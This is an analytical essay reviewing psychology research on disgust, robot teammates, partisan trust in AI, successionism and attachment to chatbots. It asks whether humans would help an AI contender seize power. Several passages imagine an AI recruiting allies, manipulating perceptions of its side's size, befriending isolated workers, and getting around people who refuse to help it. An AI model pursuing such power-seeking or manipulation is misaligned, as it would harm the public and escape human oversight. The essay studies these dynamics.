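Psychologists usually explain disgust as a defence against disease. It makes people keep away from rotting food, faeces, wounds and corpses, and it depends little on the actual risk. In an experiment by Paul Rozin and his colleagues, people didn't want to drink juice after somebody had dipped a dead cockroach in it, even though the cockroach was sterile. Objects can also seem tainted by a person's character. Many people say they would be reluctant to wear a sweater that had belonged to Hitler, even after a wash.

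People also say that cheats and torturers disgust them. Some researchers think this is physical disgust extended to morals, while others think people are mostly borrowing a strong word for anger. Either way, moral disgust is useful for condemning others in public. Liu and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Bad People Alert*, argue that expressing disgust at a person signals that the person has a bad character, not only that a single act was wrong.

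Disgust could therefore keep people from an AI in two ways. People might recoil from contact with it, or expect their neighbours to be disgusted by anyone who dealt with it. The second doesn't require anyone to find the AI itself disgusting. It is close to the hatred of traitors, and would depend just as much on living among people who were still resisting.

### Would human enemies be more disgusting?

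Disgust has long played a part in conflicts between humans. Nazi propaganda compared Jews to rats and lice, and Hutu extremists in Rwanda called Tutsis cockroaches before and during the genocide of 1994. People who are easily disgusted tend to be more hostile to immigrants. Some psychologists explain this as an overactive defence against unfamiliar diseases.

Propagandists can make human enemies seem disgusting because humans sweat, bleed, eat strange food and catch diseases. An AI does none of these things, so it would be hard to make people feel disgust at one, or at the data centre it runs in. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people might even prefer robots to humans where they are worried about infection.

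The stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and her colleagues developed, gives another reason to expect less disgust at AI. In this model, people's feelings about a group depend on how warm and how competent it seems. They feel disgust and contempt mostly for groups that seem neither, such as drug addicts, and envy for groups that seem competent but cold. *When the Source Is Artificial* (Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues, 2026) places AI nearer the envied groups, because people rate it as highly competent and disagree about its warmth. An AI that looked likely to win power would presumably seem even more competent. But the model isn't a reliable guide to what propaganda can do, since the Nazis described Jews as vermin as well as cunning and powerful.

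Nobody seems to have asked the same people how disgusted they would be by an AI contender and by a human enemy, so the comparison rests on indirect reasoning. Strong disgust at other humans does not always prevent an alliance with them. Spanish chroniclers of the conquest of Mexico wrote with revulsion about human sacrifice, yet Cortés fought beside the Tlaxcalans, who practised it.

### Faces that are almost human

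The best-known evidence that machines can be repulsive concerns their looks. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots look almost human but slightly wrong. People then find them unsettling, and warm to them again only if they come to look fully human. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley.

Later studies have found something like the uncanny valley. A meta-analysis of virtual avatars, *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience*, found that people rated moderately realistic characters as eerier than crude or highly realistic ones. In *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks*, participants rated androids as less likeable, friendly and relaxed than both plainly mechanical robots and real people. However, they generally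 saw androids and robots as more like each other than like humans.

Whether this feeling is disgust is less clear. *Will you accept a virtual human as a friend?* defines eeriness as a feeling of "disgust and strangeness", so its measure can't separate eeriness from disgust. *Understanding the influence of AI labels on consumer psychology* lists three explanations for the uncanny valley. Almost-human things may remind people of corpses, their flaws may look like signs of disease, or people may find it uncomfortable not to know whether they are looking at a human. The disease explanation would make the reaction a kind of disgust, but the other two could produce fear or confusion. De Freitas and colleagues' question about feeling creeped out and uneasy doesn't separate disgust from fear or confusion either.

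The uncanny valley may not matter much to which side people choose. It applies to machines that imitate human bodies badly, and an AI seeking allies could avoid it by using an obviously mechanical robot or no body at all.

### Text and pleasant voices

Most people who use AI encounter it as text or a voice, so there is no clammy skin or dead eyes to disgust them. *From robots to chatbots* lists distorted or synthetic voices among the things that can trigger the uncanny valley effect, but a voice that sounds like a friendly human should avoid most of that problem.

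People can still object to talking to a machine. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), one user of a text chatbot said that its being a chatbot "made it annoying". Another felt uncomfortable because it wasn't a real person, and a third didn't trust software that couldn't feel emotions. Others knew the chatbot was automated and still found it kind or understanding. Annoyance, discomfort and mistrust could make someone reluctant to help an AI, but a useful offer could overcome them more easily than disgust.

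People can find a machine's mind eerie even when its face isn't ugly. In 2017 the psychologists Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler showed people an emotional conversation between two virtual characters, and viewers found it eerier if they believed the characters were autonomous AIs. In De Freitas and colleagues' fourth experiment, however, people who had heard that robots could be conscious felt more comfortable with them. Perhaps people like the idea of a shop assistant with a mind but find it creepy to watch machines comfort each other. Neither experiment tested how people would feel about an AI that had a mind and wanted power.

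### Disgust at what AI makes

Some recent experiments did measure disgust at AI without a face, mostly at things it had written or made. Across seven experiments, *The AI-Authorship Effect* (Kirk and Givi, 2025) found that customers became less loyal to a company when they believed an AI had written its emotional messages. They saw the messages as inauthentic and felt moral disgust at them. They minded less if the message was factual or if the AI had only edited it.

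They also minded less if the AI signed the message. Newswise's *Do customers perceive AI written communications as less authentic* gives the example of a memo signed by "The Summit Apparel AI Chatbot", which people viewed more favourably than AI text signed by a company representative. Much of the disgust therefore seems to have been at people passing off a machine's feelings as their own. If that holds in politics, an AI that openly asked for support might arouse less disgust than a human leader whose stirring speeches turned out to be written by an AI.

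Gabbiadini and colleagues showed 138 people, nearly all Italian, a nine-second video of a basketball going into a hoop. They told some that an AI had made it and others that a professional had, then asked how they felt about its maker. Those who thought it was an AI reported more negative emotions (2.65 against 1.88 on a seven-point scale), and visible mistakes in the video made no significant difference. But this score combined disgust with anger, fear, anxiety and sadness, and counted a lack of joy, happiness or desire as negative, so it can't show whether anybody was disgusted. Pauketat and Anthis asked about disgust separately in their survey of Americans, but their main index averaged it with contempt, anger, horror, fear and anxiety. The emotions that best predicted how much moral consideration people gave AIs were positive.

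The clearest separate measure concerns people's feelings about their own work. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three experiments with 651 people in the United States and Britain. Creative work made with AI's help was associated with more disgust, guilt and shame, which the researchers together call "existential ick", than work made without it. People also felt that the AI-assisted work was less authentically theirs and held less of their love.

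The people in these experiments were uneasy about what they themselves had done with a machine. Helping an AI take over a country is a very different act, but this unease is closer to the threat to a person's identity than disgust at a robot's face is. Someone who joined an AI might feel a much stronger version of it, and improving the AI's manners or appearance would not remove it. However, many people feel slightly shabby about using AI for creative work and do it anyway because it saves them an afternoon.

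### Getting used to it

Disgust can fade with exposure. Rozin found that medical students became less disgusted by death and dead bodies after a few months of dissecting a cadaver, although they remained about as squeamish as before about other things. People can probably get used to computers in the same way.

The evidence about AI itself is limited. In Gabbiadini and colleagues' study, people who used ChatGPT more were less anxious about interacting with AI (a correlation of −0.36), but this may only mean that anxious people avoid ChatGPT. ChatGPT use was unrelated to negative emotions about the video's maker (−0.01), though that figure includes participants who thought the maker was human. Ladak and colleagues found that substratism was related to how much people interacted with AI, but it is unclear which affects the other.

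Experiments that follow people over time would be more informative. Zhuang and colleagues cite a game in which players entrusted coins to a human or robot partner. Players cooperated with both about equally at first, but came to trust the robots more as the games went on. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that repeated contact might reduce bias against humanlike robots, particularly if the robots are on "your side". Experiments with mixed teams of people and robots have tested something close to this. There is no good evidence on whether disgust in particular fades with months of use.

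Rozin's students got used to dead bodies but not to disgusting things in general, so comfort with AI may not carry over to a new situation. Someone who happily asks a chatbot for recipes has got used to an assistant that does as it is told. They might find taking orders from it new and unpleasant, especially if the orders concerned other people. But if an AI had already been running someone's office for years, its orders might not sound very different from what that person was used to.

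### Refusing whatever the benefit

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, reports two studies that asked people about four uses of AI. Most participants did not oppose them, but most of those who did said they would still be opposed even if the AI proved beneficial. The researchers think these opponents acted on a moral intuition and justified it afterwards.

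Unlike an ordinary threshold for joining, a refusal like that wouldn't weaken if the AI made a better offer or became more likely to win. Even a minority of people who refused this way could matter if they held the right jobs. For example, an AI that needed a power station would have to find a way around an engineer who refused to help whatever it offered.

The refusal may come from fear rather than disgust. In earlier debates about genetically modified food, many opponents also said that no benefit could justify it and that the idea disgusted them. Some psychologists concluded that people often said they were disgusted when they meant that they feared unforeseen harm, and that this fear predicted absolute opposition better than disgust did. If opposition to AI is similar, it might weaken once people had lived safely with AI for a while, or when they faced something they feared more. Survey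 respondents can say "never" without giving anything up, but an opponent of AI whose town was about to fall might have to weigh that principle against their children's safety.

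## When do people favour an AI over other humans?

People who reject AI in a survey are usually thinking of machines in general, not of a machine on their own team. In laboratory games, people treat robot teammates better than they treat human opponents, and they start doing so within minutes of meeting the robots.

### Noise blasts

Marlena Fraune and several colleagues have run experiments in which players on mixed teams of humans and robots can inflict unpleasant noise on each other. *Our Robots, Our Team* describes the 2020 version. Students came to a laboratory at New Mexico State University four at a time, introduced themselves to one another and put on red or blue armbands. Each team had two humans and two robots. The teams guessed the prices of things like couches and watches, and the closer team won the round. Someone on the winning team then decided how loud a blast of noise each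 of the eight players would hear, including themselves.

The students had to give every player a different volume, so they could not treat everyone equally. The choices ran from 80 decibels, which the researchers compared to ordinary piano practice, to 135, which they compared to a live rock band. They put the threshold of pain at 120. They told the students that the robots heard much as humans do and disliked the noise about as much. In fact each student played alone against a computer program, and no blast exceeded 100 decibels.

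The 81 students gave their teammates quieter blasts than their opponents, and gave humans quieter blasts than robots. Being on the same team had a much larger effect than being human (0.59 versus 0.18, on an effect-size scale from 0 to 1). The students even gave robot teammates quieter blasts than human opponents, although those opponents were fellow students they had just met.

Fraune and colleagues had found the same thing in 2017, and again in a study of 102 people in the United States. The robots in the earlier work were less than a foot tall and looked like upturned cups with eyes. In the study of 102 people, some participants were the only human on a team of four, and the make-up of the team made no difference to the results. These participants came closer than those in any other experiment to the position of the first person to join an AI, who would have no human company, but they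 knew the game would soon be over.

The 2020 study tested whether the robots had to look human. Some students had Naos as teammates, small humanoid robots that greeted them in English. Others had iRobot Creates, which have the same body as a Roomba vacuum cleaner and could only beep. The students treated the Naos more like the human players, but they gave even the Creates on their own team quieter blasts than the humans on the other team.

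The students liked their robot teammates about as much as their human opponents (5.64 against 5.57 on a seven-point scale from dislike to like), but they felt more like part of a group with the robots (4.49 against 3.73). Those who felt this more strongly, or who found their robot teammates more useful, tended to give the robots quieter blasts, though the correlations were modest (−0.26 and −0.33 respectively). Their feelings about the opponents showed no such correlation with the volumes they chose. They seem to have been looking after their own team more than punishing the other one, which someone could do even with a strong substratist bias.

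People still treat robot teammates less well than human ones. Human teammates got the quietest blasts, and in the earlier studies team membership mattered more for humans than for robots. In 2020 this difference appeared in how much the students liked the players. They rated human teammates 0.63 points above human opponents, but robot teammates only 0.32 points above robot opponents. The noise blasts showed no such difference. If the pattern in the earlier studies is general, a human faction would inspire more team spirit than an AI would, and the AI might lose its followers more easily.

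Fraune calls the blasts painful, but the students mostly didn't see them that way. When they rated in the survey whether the players had felt pain, the average answers for both humans and robots fell between 3.2 and 3.8 on a scale where 4 was neutral. So the students probably thought they were choosing whom to annoy rather than whom to hurt. Somebody had to get the loud blasts, and the students lost nothing by sparing a robot.

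The program also made teammates' blasts quieter than opponents', so the students may have been reciprocating. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the 2017 study set volumes about a fifth lower for teammates before they had heard any blasts themselves.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers assigned the teams at random, so nobody chose a side. The experiments show how people behave once they are already on the same side as a machine. The participants' position is closer to that of an officer who discovers that an AI adviser has been giving the orders than to that of someone deciding whether to enlist.

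### Foreign robots and bad teammates

A robot can also be given a nationality. Häring, Kuchenbrandt and André (2014), in *Would You Like to Play with Me?*, had 38 Germans play cards with two Nao robots, Maik and Malik. Maik wore a German flag and supposedly had German programmers, while Malik's flag and supposed programmers were Egyptian. In each round, one player drew an adjective, the other players offered two nouns, and the first player picked the noun that matched better. Whoever had offered that noun earned a point.

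Maik was the partner and Malik the rival for half of the participants, and the roles were reversed for the rest. Participants could enter a draw for €50 if they and their partner together scored more than twice as many points as the rival. This incentive was barely enough to get them to cooperate with Malik, the foreign robot. Each participant had seven points to award. Those partnered with Maik gave it an average of 1.71 more points than Malik, while those partnered with Malik gave it an average of only 0.90 more than Maik. Seven points can't be split evenly, so anyone who favoured Malik had to give it at least one point more. The average below one therefore means that some participants gave more points to Maik, the German robot they were supposed to beat.

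Participants who had Malik as a partner also found the game harder, and they felt no closer to Malik than those who had it as a rival. Both of the other players were machines, so nobody had to choose between a machine and a person. But the results suggest that people may also apply the divisions between human groups to robots. For example, a German general might work happily with a German AI but cooperate with a foreign one only as far as a deal required.

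People can turn against a robot on their own side, too. *The black sheep effect* (Steain, Stanton and Stevens, 2019) tested whether people judge a bad robot teammate more harshly than an equally bad outsider. Psychology students in Sydney watched three cups change places on a screen and tried to track the one hiding an object, while two Nao robots advised them. "Psyc Bot" supposedly used a method developed by psychologists at the students' own university, and "Eng Bot" one developed by engineers in Cape Town.

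In the first experiment, the robots behaved alike, and 15 of the 18 students picked Psyc Bot as their partner for a further task. In the second, with 72 students, one robot gave the right answer 90% of the time and the other 70%. The researchers report that students rated a poorly performing Psyc Bot as less intelligent, trustworthy and warm than a poorly performing Eng Bot.

The students saw a robot that kept disagreeing with them, not a disloyal one, because they never found out which answers were right. The design also makes some comparisons hard to interpret. Students chose to sit further from a poor Psyc Bot than from Eng Bot, but Eng Bot was good whenever Psyc Bot was poor, so they may simply have preferred the better robot. Their behaviour during the game was more forgiving than their ratings. They took Eng Bot's advice less often when it performed badly, but performance made no significant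 difference to how often they took Psyc Bot's. A robot that actually betrayed its team would probably fare worse, judging by the gamblers who felt that the two robot lamps had set them up.

The first experiment also produced a result the researchers hadn't planned for. Students switched to a robot's answer 22% of the time when one robot disagreed with them, and 54% of the time when both robots agreed on a different answer. The students wanted the right answer and may have reasoned that two advisers are less likely to be wrong than one. But if people deciding whether to join a side also count the machines already on it, an AI that controlled many systems could make its side look bigger than it was.

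### Choosing an AI over the other party

The division between Democrats and Republicans is far more serious than one marked by armbands or flag stickers. *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* reports three studies of which sources Americans consult. In the first, a nationally representative sample of 1,054 adults preferred AI to human sources for information about political conflicts.

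In the second study, 284 people did a political fact-checking task with a financial incentive. They preferred an AI source to one from the opposing party by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.47). They also preferred it to a source from their own party, though by less (d = 0.23), even though they recognised that all the sources were equally competent. In the third study, 277 people sorted shapes into categories, where politics was irrelevant. They still preferred the AI to someone from the other party (d = 0.19), but not to someone from their own.

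The researchers think that people value AI because it seems neutral. Their modelling of how participants reached their decisions showed that participants built up a case against the partisans while deciding, rather than leaning towards the AI from the start. Fordham University's *Laura Globig*, a page about one of the researchers, suggests that people chose AI over their own side in political tasks because they know that humans can be biased.

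A larger experiment on news found no such advantage for AI. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, showed 2,011 Americans pairs of made-up Facebook posts. Half the participants chose the post they trusted more, and half chose the one they would rather read. The posts appeared to come from Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious outlet called "AI News", which supposedly worked without human involvement. The researchers used the same headlines for different outlets so that participants would react to the source rather than the story.

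Participants picked a post from their own side's outlet as more trustworthy 64% of the time, compared with 41% for AI News and 40% for the other side's outlet. When they chose what to read, the figures were 58%, 45% and 42%. The researchers had expected AI News to beat the other side's outlet, but the difference was not statistically significant for either trust or reading choice. Even people who trusted AI in general rated AI News no higher than the other side's outlet.

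The two sets of results may differ because the AI had a different task in each. An AI that checks a claim is acting as an adviser, and people may think computers are good at checking claims. An unknown outlet that produces news without human involvement has to decide what is worth reporting, and people may worry that it makes things up.

In both cases, though, people from the other party got no advantage over an AI for being human. Zoizner and colleagues' participants did generally favour humans, since they were 11 percentage points more likely to trust an article with a human author than one with an AI author. But this advantage disappeared when the humans ran an outlet that supported the opposing party.

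Choosing a source is very different from choosing a ruler, and these participants gave up nothing for their preference. Chen, Shan and Yang (2026), in *An Identity Approach to Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence*, designed an experiment to measure how much people would give up. They planned to recruit 600 people to act as employers and divide tasks between a human from their own group and a second worker, who might be a human or an AI from either group. In one study the groups are political parties, and the AI models are ones that political scientists have rated as leaning towards one party or the other. In the other study, people and models are grouped by whether they prefer Klee or Kandinsky, as in Tajfel's experiments.

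The researchers vary how much money each worker earns for the employer to estimate how much profit a Democrat will give up to avoid hiring a Republican, and how much to avoid hiring an AI that leans Democratic. If Democrats give up more profit to avoid the Republican, a worker's party matters more to them than whether the worker is human, at least in hiring. The experiment was due to run until the end of 2026.

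### An AI that agrees with you

Wingen and colleagues found that an AI can win people's trust without being neutral, by seeming to share their politics. *When AI is (not) in your camp* reports the same effect across five studies with 3,293 people in the United States and Germany. In one study, a chatbot's recommendation of a charity seems to have influenced real donations among people who hadn't heard of the charity, although this came from an exploratory analysis.

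People may favour an AI that shares their views without noticing it. In the first of two experiments in *Artificial Ideologies*, 483 participants talked to an AI assistant that was either presented as neutral or shared their views on politics, race or gender. They rated the assistant that agreed with them as more objective than the neutral one, and this explained why they were more willing to let it make decisions. So some people who praise an AI for being unbiased may be responding to its agreement with them.

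An AI contender can appeal to opposing groups more easily than a human politician can. A politician who tells the left one thing and the right another usually gets caught, because speeches are public. An AI talks to millions of people privately, and each of them could come away thinking that it was objective and happened to agree with them. They would start to disagree about it once it had to make a decision that affected all of them.

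However, an AI that shares people's views has only limited influence over them. In the second experiment, 636 people voted on a local zoning measure after an AI argued against their own side's usual position. Liberals were less likely to support the measure after hearing from the AI, but conservatives were unaffected.

Politics can also make people poor supervisors of an AI that treats others unfairly. In three experiments from the EASP programme, Terence Dores Cruz and his colleagues had about 5,800 people review an algorithm's recommendations on financial support for locals and immigrants. The reviewers often failed to correct its errors or made them worse, and Democrats and Republicans were biased in different ways. Rewards for accuracy helped only a little, and mostly with Democrats. None of these reviewers had joined the algorithm's side, but an AI contender that mistreated an unpopular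 group might not need supporters if the people who were supposed to stop it approved or didn't care enough to object.

### Losing to a machine

Sometimes people prefer an AI to a human because losing to it hurts less. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, asked people to imagine a company replacing its staff with either new employees or robots. According to Reynolds (2019), in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*, 67% of participants preferred the company to bring in other humans when they imagined being observers, but only 40% did when they imagined losing their own job.

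Granulo and colleagues found that being replaced by a robot threatened people's sense of themselves less than being replaced by another person, as Tajfel and Turner's theory would predict. People don't usually measure their worth against a machine, but someone who loses a job to another person may infer that the replacement was better, or at least that the boss thought so. This may also help explain why more people accepted a low offer of ten cents from an AI than from a human.

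The preference also appears among workers for whom replacement is a real possibility. Big Think reports that the researchers also surveyed 296 manufacturing workers. A third of them expected technology to replace them soon, but the workers still preferred robots to humans as replacements. Christoph Fuchs, one of the researchers, told the Technical University of Munich (2019) that employee representatives might react less strongly to automation than to outsourcing.

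By the same logic, a president about to lose power might rather give it up to an AI than to a hated rival. It would be less humiliating, and the rival would lose too. The president's supporters might see things differently, because 67% of people in the experiment preferred a human replacement when somebody else's job was at stake. That figure is arguably the more relevant one, since siding with an AI is usually a decision about what happens to other people.

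Participants also saw robots as the greater threat to their economic future. Someone who loses a job to a colleague can look for the same kind of job elsewhere, but if a robot takes it, the whole occupation may be disappearing. Politicians would face a similar problem, because they can hope to win back power from a human rival at the next election but might lose it to an AI permanently.

People could also more easily dismiss the robots of 2019 as a different sort of thing. ScienceBlog's *AI Job Losses Trigger Different Spending Than Human Layoffs* describes newer experiments in which replacement by AI threatened people's sense of control, while replacement by humans threatened their need to belong. An AI that can learn and improve by itself made people feel powerless. An AI contending for political power would presumably make people feel even more powerless, and some would resist it, while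 others might decide that resistance was pointless.

### Thinking less of other people

An AI could also make it easier to act against other humans by lowering people's opinion of humans in general. In the experiment described earlier from Kim and McGill (2024), *AI-induced dehumanization*, people who had watched a robot dance were more willing to approve of poor treatment for employees. Their explanation is that a machine with apparent feelings seems closer to human, so people judge humans and machines by more similar standards. Because people still think the machine has less of a mind than a person, their opinion of people falls.

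In another of their experiments, 280 people read an article saying either that AI had become very good at understanding and responding to emotions or that it was still bad at this. They then rated AI and a random stranger on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human being). Those who read that AI was good with emotions rated AI higher than the other group did (41 versus 27) and the stranger lower (78 versus 83).

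Next, everyone read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose either an Amazon or a Costco gift card to receive if they won a $25 draw. Of those who had read about emotionally capable AI, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others. In another experiment, 331 people could donate a $0.25 bonus to a mental health fund for customer service staff. About 37% donated after reading about a virtual assistant that responded to customers' emotions, compared with 50% after reading about one that only summarised customers' details.

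These effects are modest, and several only just reached statistical significance. The participants were also not choosing between an AI and a person. Picking an Amazon gift card despite the conditions in Amazon's warehouses is a little callous, in a way many people are every day, but it is far from helping a machine take power over warehouse workers. Still, this kind of callousness is useful to anyone who wants people to go along with harming others.

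Two of the experiments bear on what kind of AI would have this effect. In one, 651 people read about an AI therapist that responded to emotions, an AI that made complex medical diagnoses or a simple program that analysed surveys. Only the therapist lowered people's view of humanity, so the ability to do complex work was not enough to produce the effect.

In the other, 451 people watched the robot dance or do parkour. Some of them also read that it could see in infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Among those who hadn't read this, people who watched the robot dance had a lower opinion of human beings than people who watched it do parkour, as before. The result reversed among those who had read it. Kim and McGill think people contrasted humans with the robot because its superhuman senses put it so clearly in a different category. Jackson and colleagues thought a similar contrast would strengthen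 a common human identity.

An AI that could plausibly win power would have abilities far beyond X-ray vision. If the reversal holds for those abilities, an openly superhuman AI might remind people of what they value in each other. But most people would know the AI as a friendly assistant that helped with their tax return, which is much closer to the kind of AI that lowered people's regard for others.

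### Small stakes and harmless robots

Participants in these experiments gave up almost nothing by favouring a machine. The prizes were a €50 draw, a gift card and a few cents, and the worst harm was a noise that students didn't think was very painful. A student who subjects a stranger to a blast of noise to spare a robot might still be horrified at the idea of handing that stranger over to a robot.

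Higher stakes would strengthen people's motives to join as well as their scruples, though, because a contender for power can offer safety, wealth or revenge, and threaten those who refuse. Starving Soviet prisoners joined an army that despised them, and probably few would have done so for a small reward such as a gift card. We can't tell from the experiments which would grow faster as the stakes rose, the motives or the scruples, or whether the answer would differ between an AI and a human faction.

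The robots were also harmless. Steain and colleagues note that Naos are designed to look and behave in a non-threatening way. Fraune's robots had no goals of their own, and as far as the students knew, the noise was an ordinary part of a game that university staff had approved. Students who protected a robot were therefore cooperating with the humans in charge. A person who helped an AI contender would be defying at least some of the humans in charge, and could expect punishment if the AI lost.

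The objection that people valued the AI for its neutrality applies most strongly to the studies of political sources. An AI that seeks power has an interest in the outcome, so people would have the same reason to doubt it as to doubt a partisan. If people do find more reasons to distrust biased advisers as they deliberate, they should find more reasons to distrust the AI too. In Zoizner and colleagues' experiment, AI lost its advantage over the other party merely by running its own news outlet.

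People sometimes want an outsider to rule them because they distrust their neighbours. From the late twelfth century, many Italian cities hired a chief magistrate, the podestà, from another city because a stranger had no local family or party to favour. They usually hired him for a year or less and investigated his conduct before he could leave. People in a bitterly divided country might like the idea of an AI in that role. The danger is that, unlike a podestà, the AI might be impossible to dismiss.

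Neutrality can't explain the noise-blast experiments, because the students favoured robots that were on their team and competing against humans on the other. The games gave participants no chance to defect. Researchers could add one by putting a participant on a losing team of humans and offering them a place on the winning team halfway through. The winners would be humans for some participants and robots playing for themselves for others. Nobody seems to have tried this, although it would need little more than Fraune's armbands and a few more robots.

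## Who already feels little or no barrier?

Even if most people would fight an AI to the end, a large country could still contain thousands who would help it straight away. An average can hide these people. In De Freitas and colleagues' study, for example, the average rating of robot shop assistants hid a sizeable minority with no clear preference for humans.

An April Fools' Day essay on an internet forum, which its author calls half-serious, sorts people who would side with an AI into rationalists, who would help it because they agreed with its goals, and believers, who would help it because they loved it, whatever its goals were. In the author's example, an AI wants paperclips and threatens the world with nuclear weapons to get them. Some rationalists want the paperclips too, or think that an AI with a monopoly on nuclear weapons would at least bring peace. The believers prefer staples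 but fight for the AI anyway. The author worries more about the believers, because an AI could befriend lonely people in useful jobs long before anyone noticed. The essay gives no estimate of how many believers there would be.

The distinction is useful despite the jokes, because the two types would desert an AI for different reasons. A rationalist should leave if the AI's goals change. A believer might stay, but leave if a new version with the same goals and a different personality replaced it. Other people fit neither type, because they don't share an AI's goals or feel anything for it, but think human rulers are worse.

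### People who want AI to inherit the world

The clearest rationalists are successionists, who think that AI should eventually take humanity's place, even if humans die out. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the view an appealing image in the 1980s by calling future machines our "mind children". Parents don't usually mind that their children will outlive them and run the world, so perhaps humans shouldn't mind leaving it to machines they have made.

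Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems through rewards, also compares them to children, whom parents guide for a while and then let go. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that either AI or technologically enhanced humans are bound to succeed us, and that nobody can stop this because nobody governs humanity as a whole. In his view, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and in the long run the most intelligent beings will acquire the most resources and power. Even if every step is right, this is a prediction, and it gives nobody a reason to help, because an inevitable succession would happen without their help.

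Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues that it could be good for AI to succeed humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025 on building a "worthy successor" to humanity. Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humans carry it like a torch. If AI could carry it much further, and have experiences better than any human can imagine, he saw no reason to tie morality forever to "23 chromosomes". His argument depends on the AI being conscious, because an AI that felt nothing would not carry consciousness forward. It also assumes that a good experience counts equally whoever has it. The article disagrees, arguing that value is always value to someone and that humans are valuable to humans.

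The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible. He starts from a theory in physics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy and turn it into entropy. Verdon infers that the universe favours whatever does this best, and wants people to speed the process up. He has written that his movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". But the theory doesn't imply that people should help along whatever the universe favours, any more than the physics of ageing implies that they should refuse medical treatment.

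Successionists seem to be rare. At the symposium, the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to remain a tool, and Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. But the guests included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence US policy on AI. Not all of them wanted humanity to end, and some hoped to merge with AI. But over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said he was fine with humans not surviving, because AI had learned from human writing and so something of the human spirit would live on.

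### Why successionism might spread

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit explains why these ideas might catch on whether or not they are true. Most people who build AI have heard the argument that it could destroy humanity, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Even people who don't expect a catastrophe may be sad that machines will outdo everything humans are proud of. People also like to be on the winning side of history, and are used to thinking of technological progress as good. These thoughts are uncomfortable to hold together, and Kulveit argues that ideas which relieve such discomfort spread easily. Successionism relieves a lot of it, because if AI is humanity's rightful heir, the people building it are heroes and there is less to grieve over.

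In Kulveit's view, people can already justify siding with an AI by drawing on disgust at human cruelty, the moral prestige of fighting racism, or the belief that history moves in one direction. AI systems may add to these justifications. Chatbots that claim to be conscious and talk about partnership with humans can persuade people to protect them, and those people may then repeat the chatbots' ideas.

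Kulveit expects the tension to be greatest among people close to AI development, and to grow as very powerful AI approaches. If he is right, successionists will be overrepresented in the jobs where they would be most useful to an AI contender. The symposium's guest list fits this, but it is only one event, and its organiser presumably invited people who were already interested.

Kulveit has no figures on how many people successionism has converted. He acknowledges that AI developers more often relieve the tension in other ways, such as telling themselves that the risk is low or that it's better for responsible people to build AI first. He thinks successionism is false, but his account can't show that, because a view isn't wrong just because it lets people feel like heroes. People who want to save humanity from AI get to feel like heroes too.

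A successionist might still refuse to help a particular AI. Faggella wants a worthy successor, so an AI would first have to convince him that it was worthy. Someone can also hope that AI will inherit the world in a thousand years and oppose an AI coup next week. Kulveit accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some kind of succession might be good one day, then treating it as support for whatever kind is coming. Those who do welcome whatever is coming may feel that siding with humanity would conflict with their identity. In 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. Someone who thinks like that would see defending humanity as bigotry and joining the AI as the decent thing to do.

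### People who love a particular AI

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, concluded that the chatbot system LaMDA was a person. He had been testing it for discriminatory language, and in their conversations it produced statements about a fear of being switched off. Lemoine invited a lawyer to his home to talk to LaMDA, gave documents to a US senator's office and took the story to the press. Google suspended him and later dismissed him for breaking its rules on confidential information. In a last message to colleagues, he called LaMDA "a sweet kid" and asked them to look after it.

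Lemoine lost his job over what he saw as an AI's interests, a much greater loss than any participant in the experiments suffered. But by his account, LaMDA wanted researchers to ask for its consent before experimenting on it, and Google to treat it as an employee rather than as property. He didn't think it wanted power. He appealed to other people's consciences on its behalf, as a campaigner for laboratory animals might. His actions don't show how he would have reacted if LaMDA had asked him to help it take over Google.

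Many more people campaigned to save GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for over a year until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes the protests that followed under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI brought the old model back within days for paying users, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

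Lai studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts over eight months. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship with it, and 29% mentioned users' rights. Only about 2% of the posts that could be classified were mainly about finding an alternative.

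Some of these users were believers in the forum essay's sense. They wanted that particular model, and a more capable one from the same company didn't make up for losing it. One didn't care whether GPT-5 was smarter, reasoning that plenty of smart people are unpleasant.

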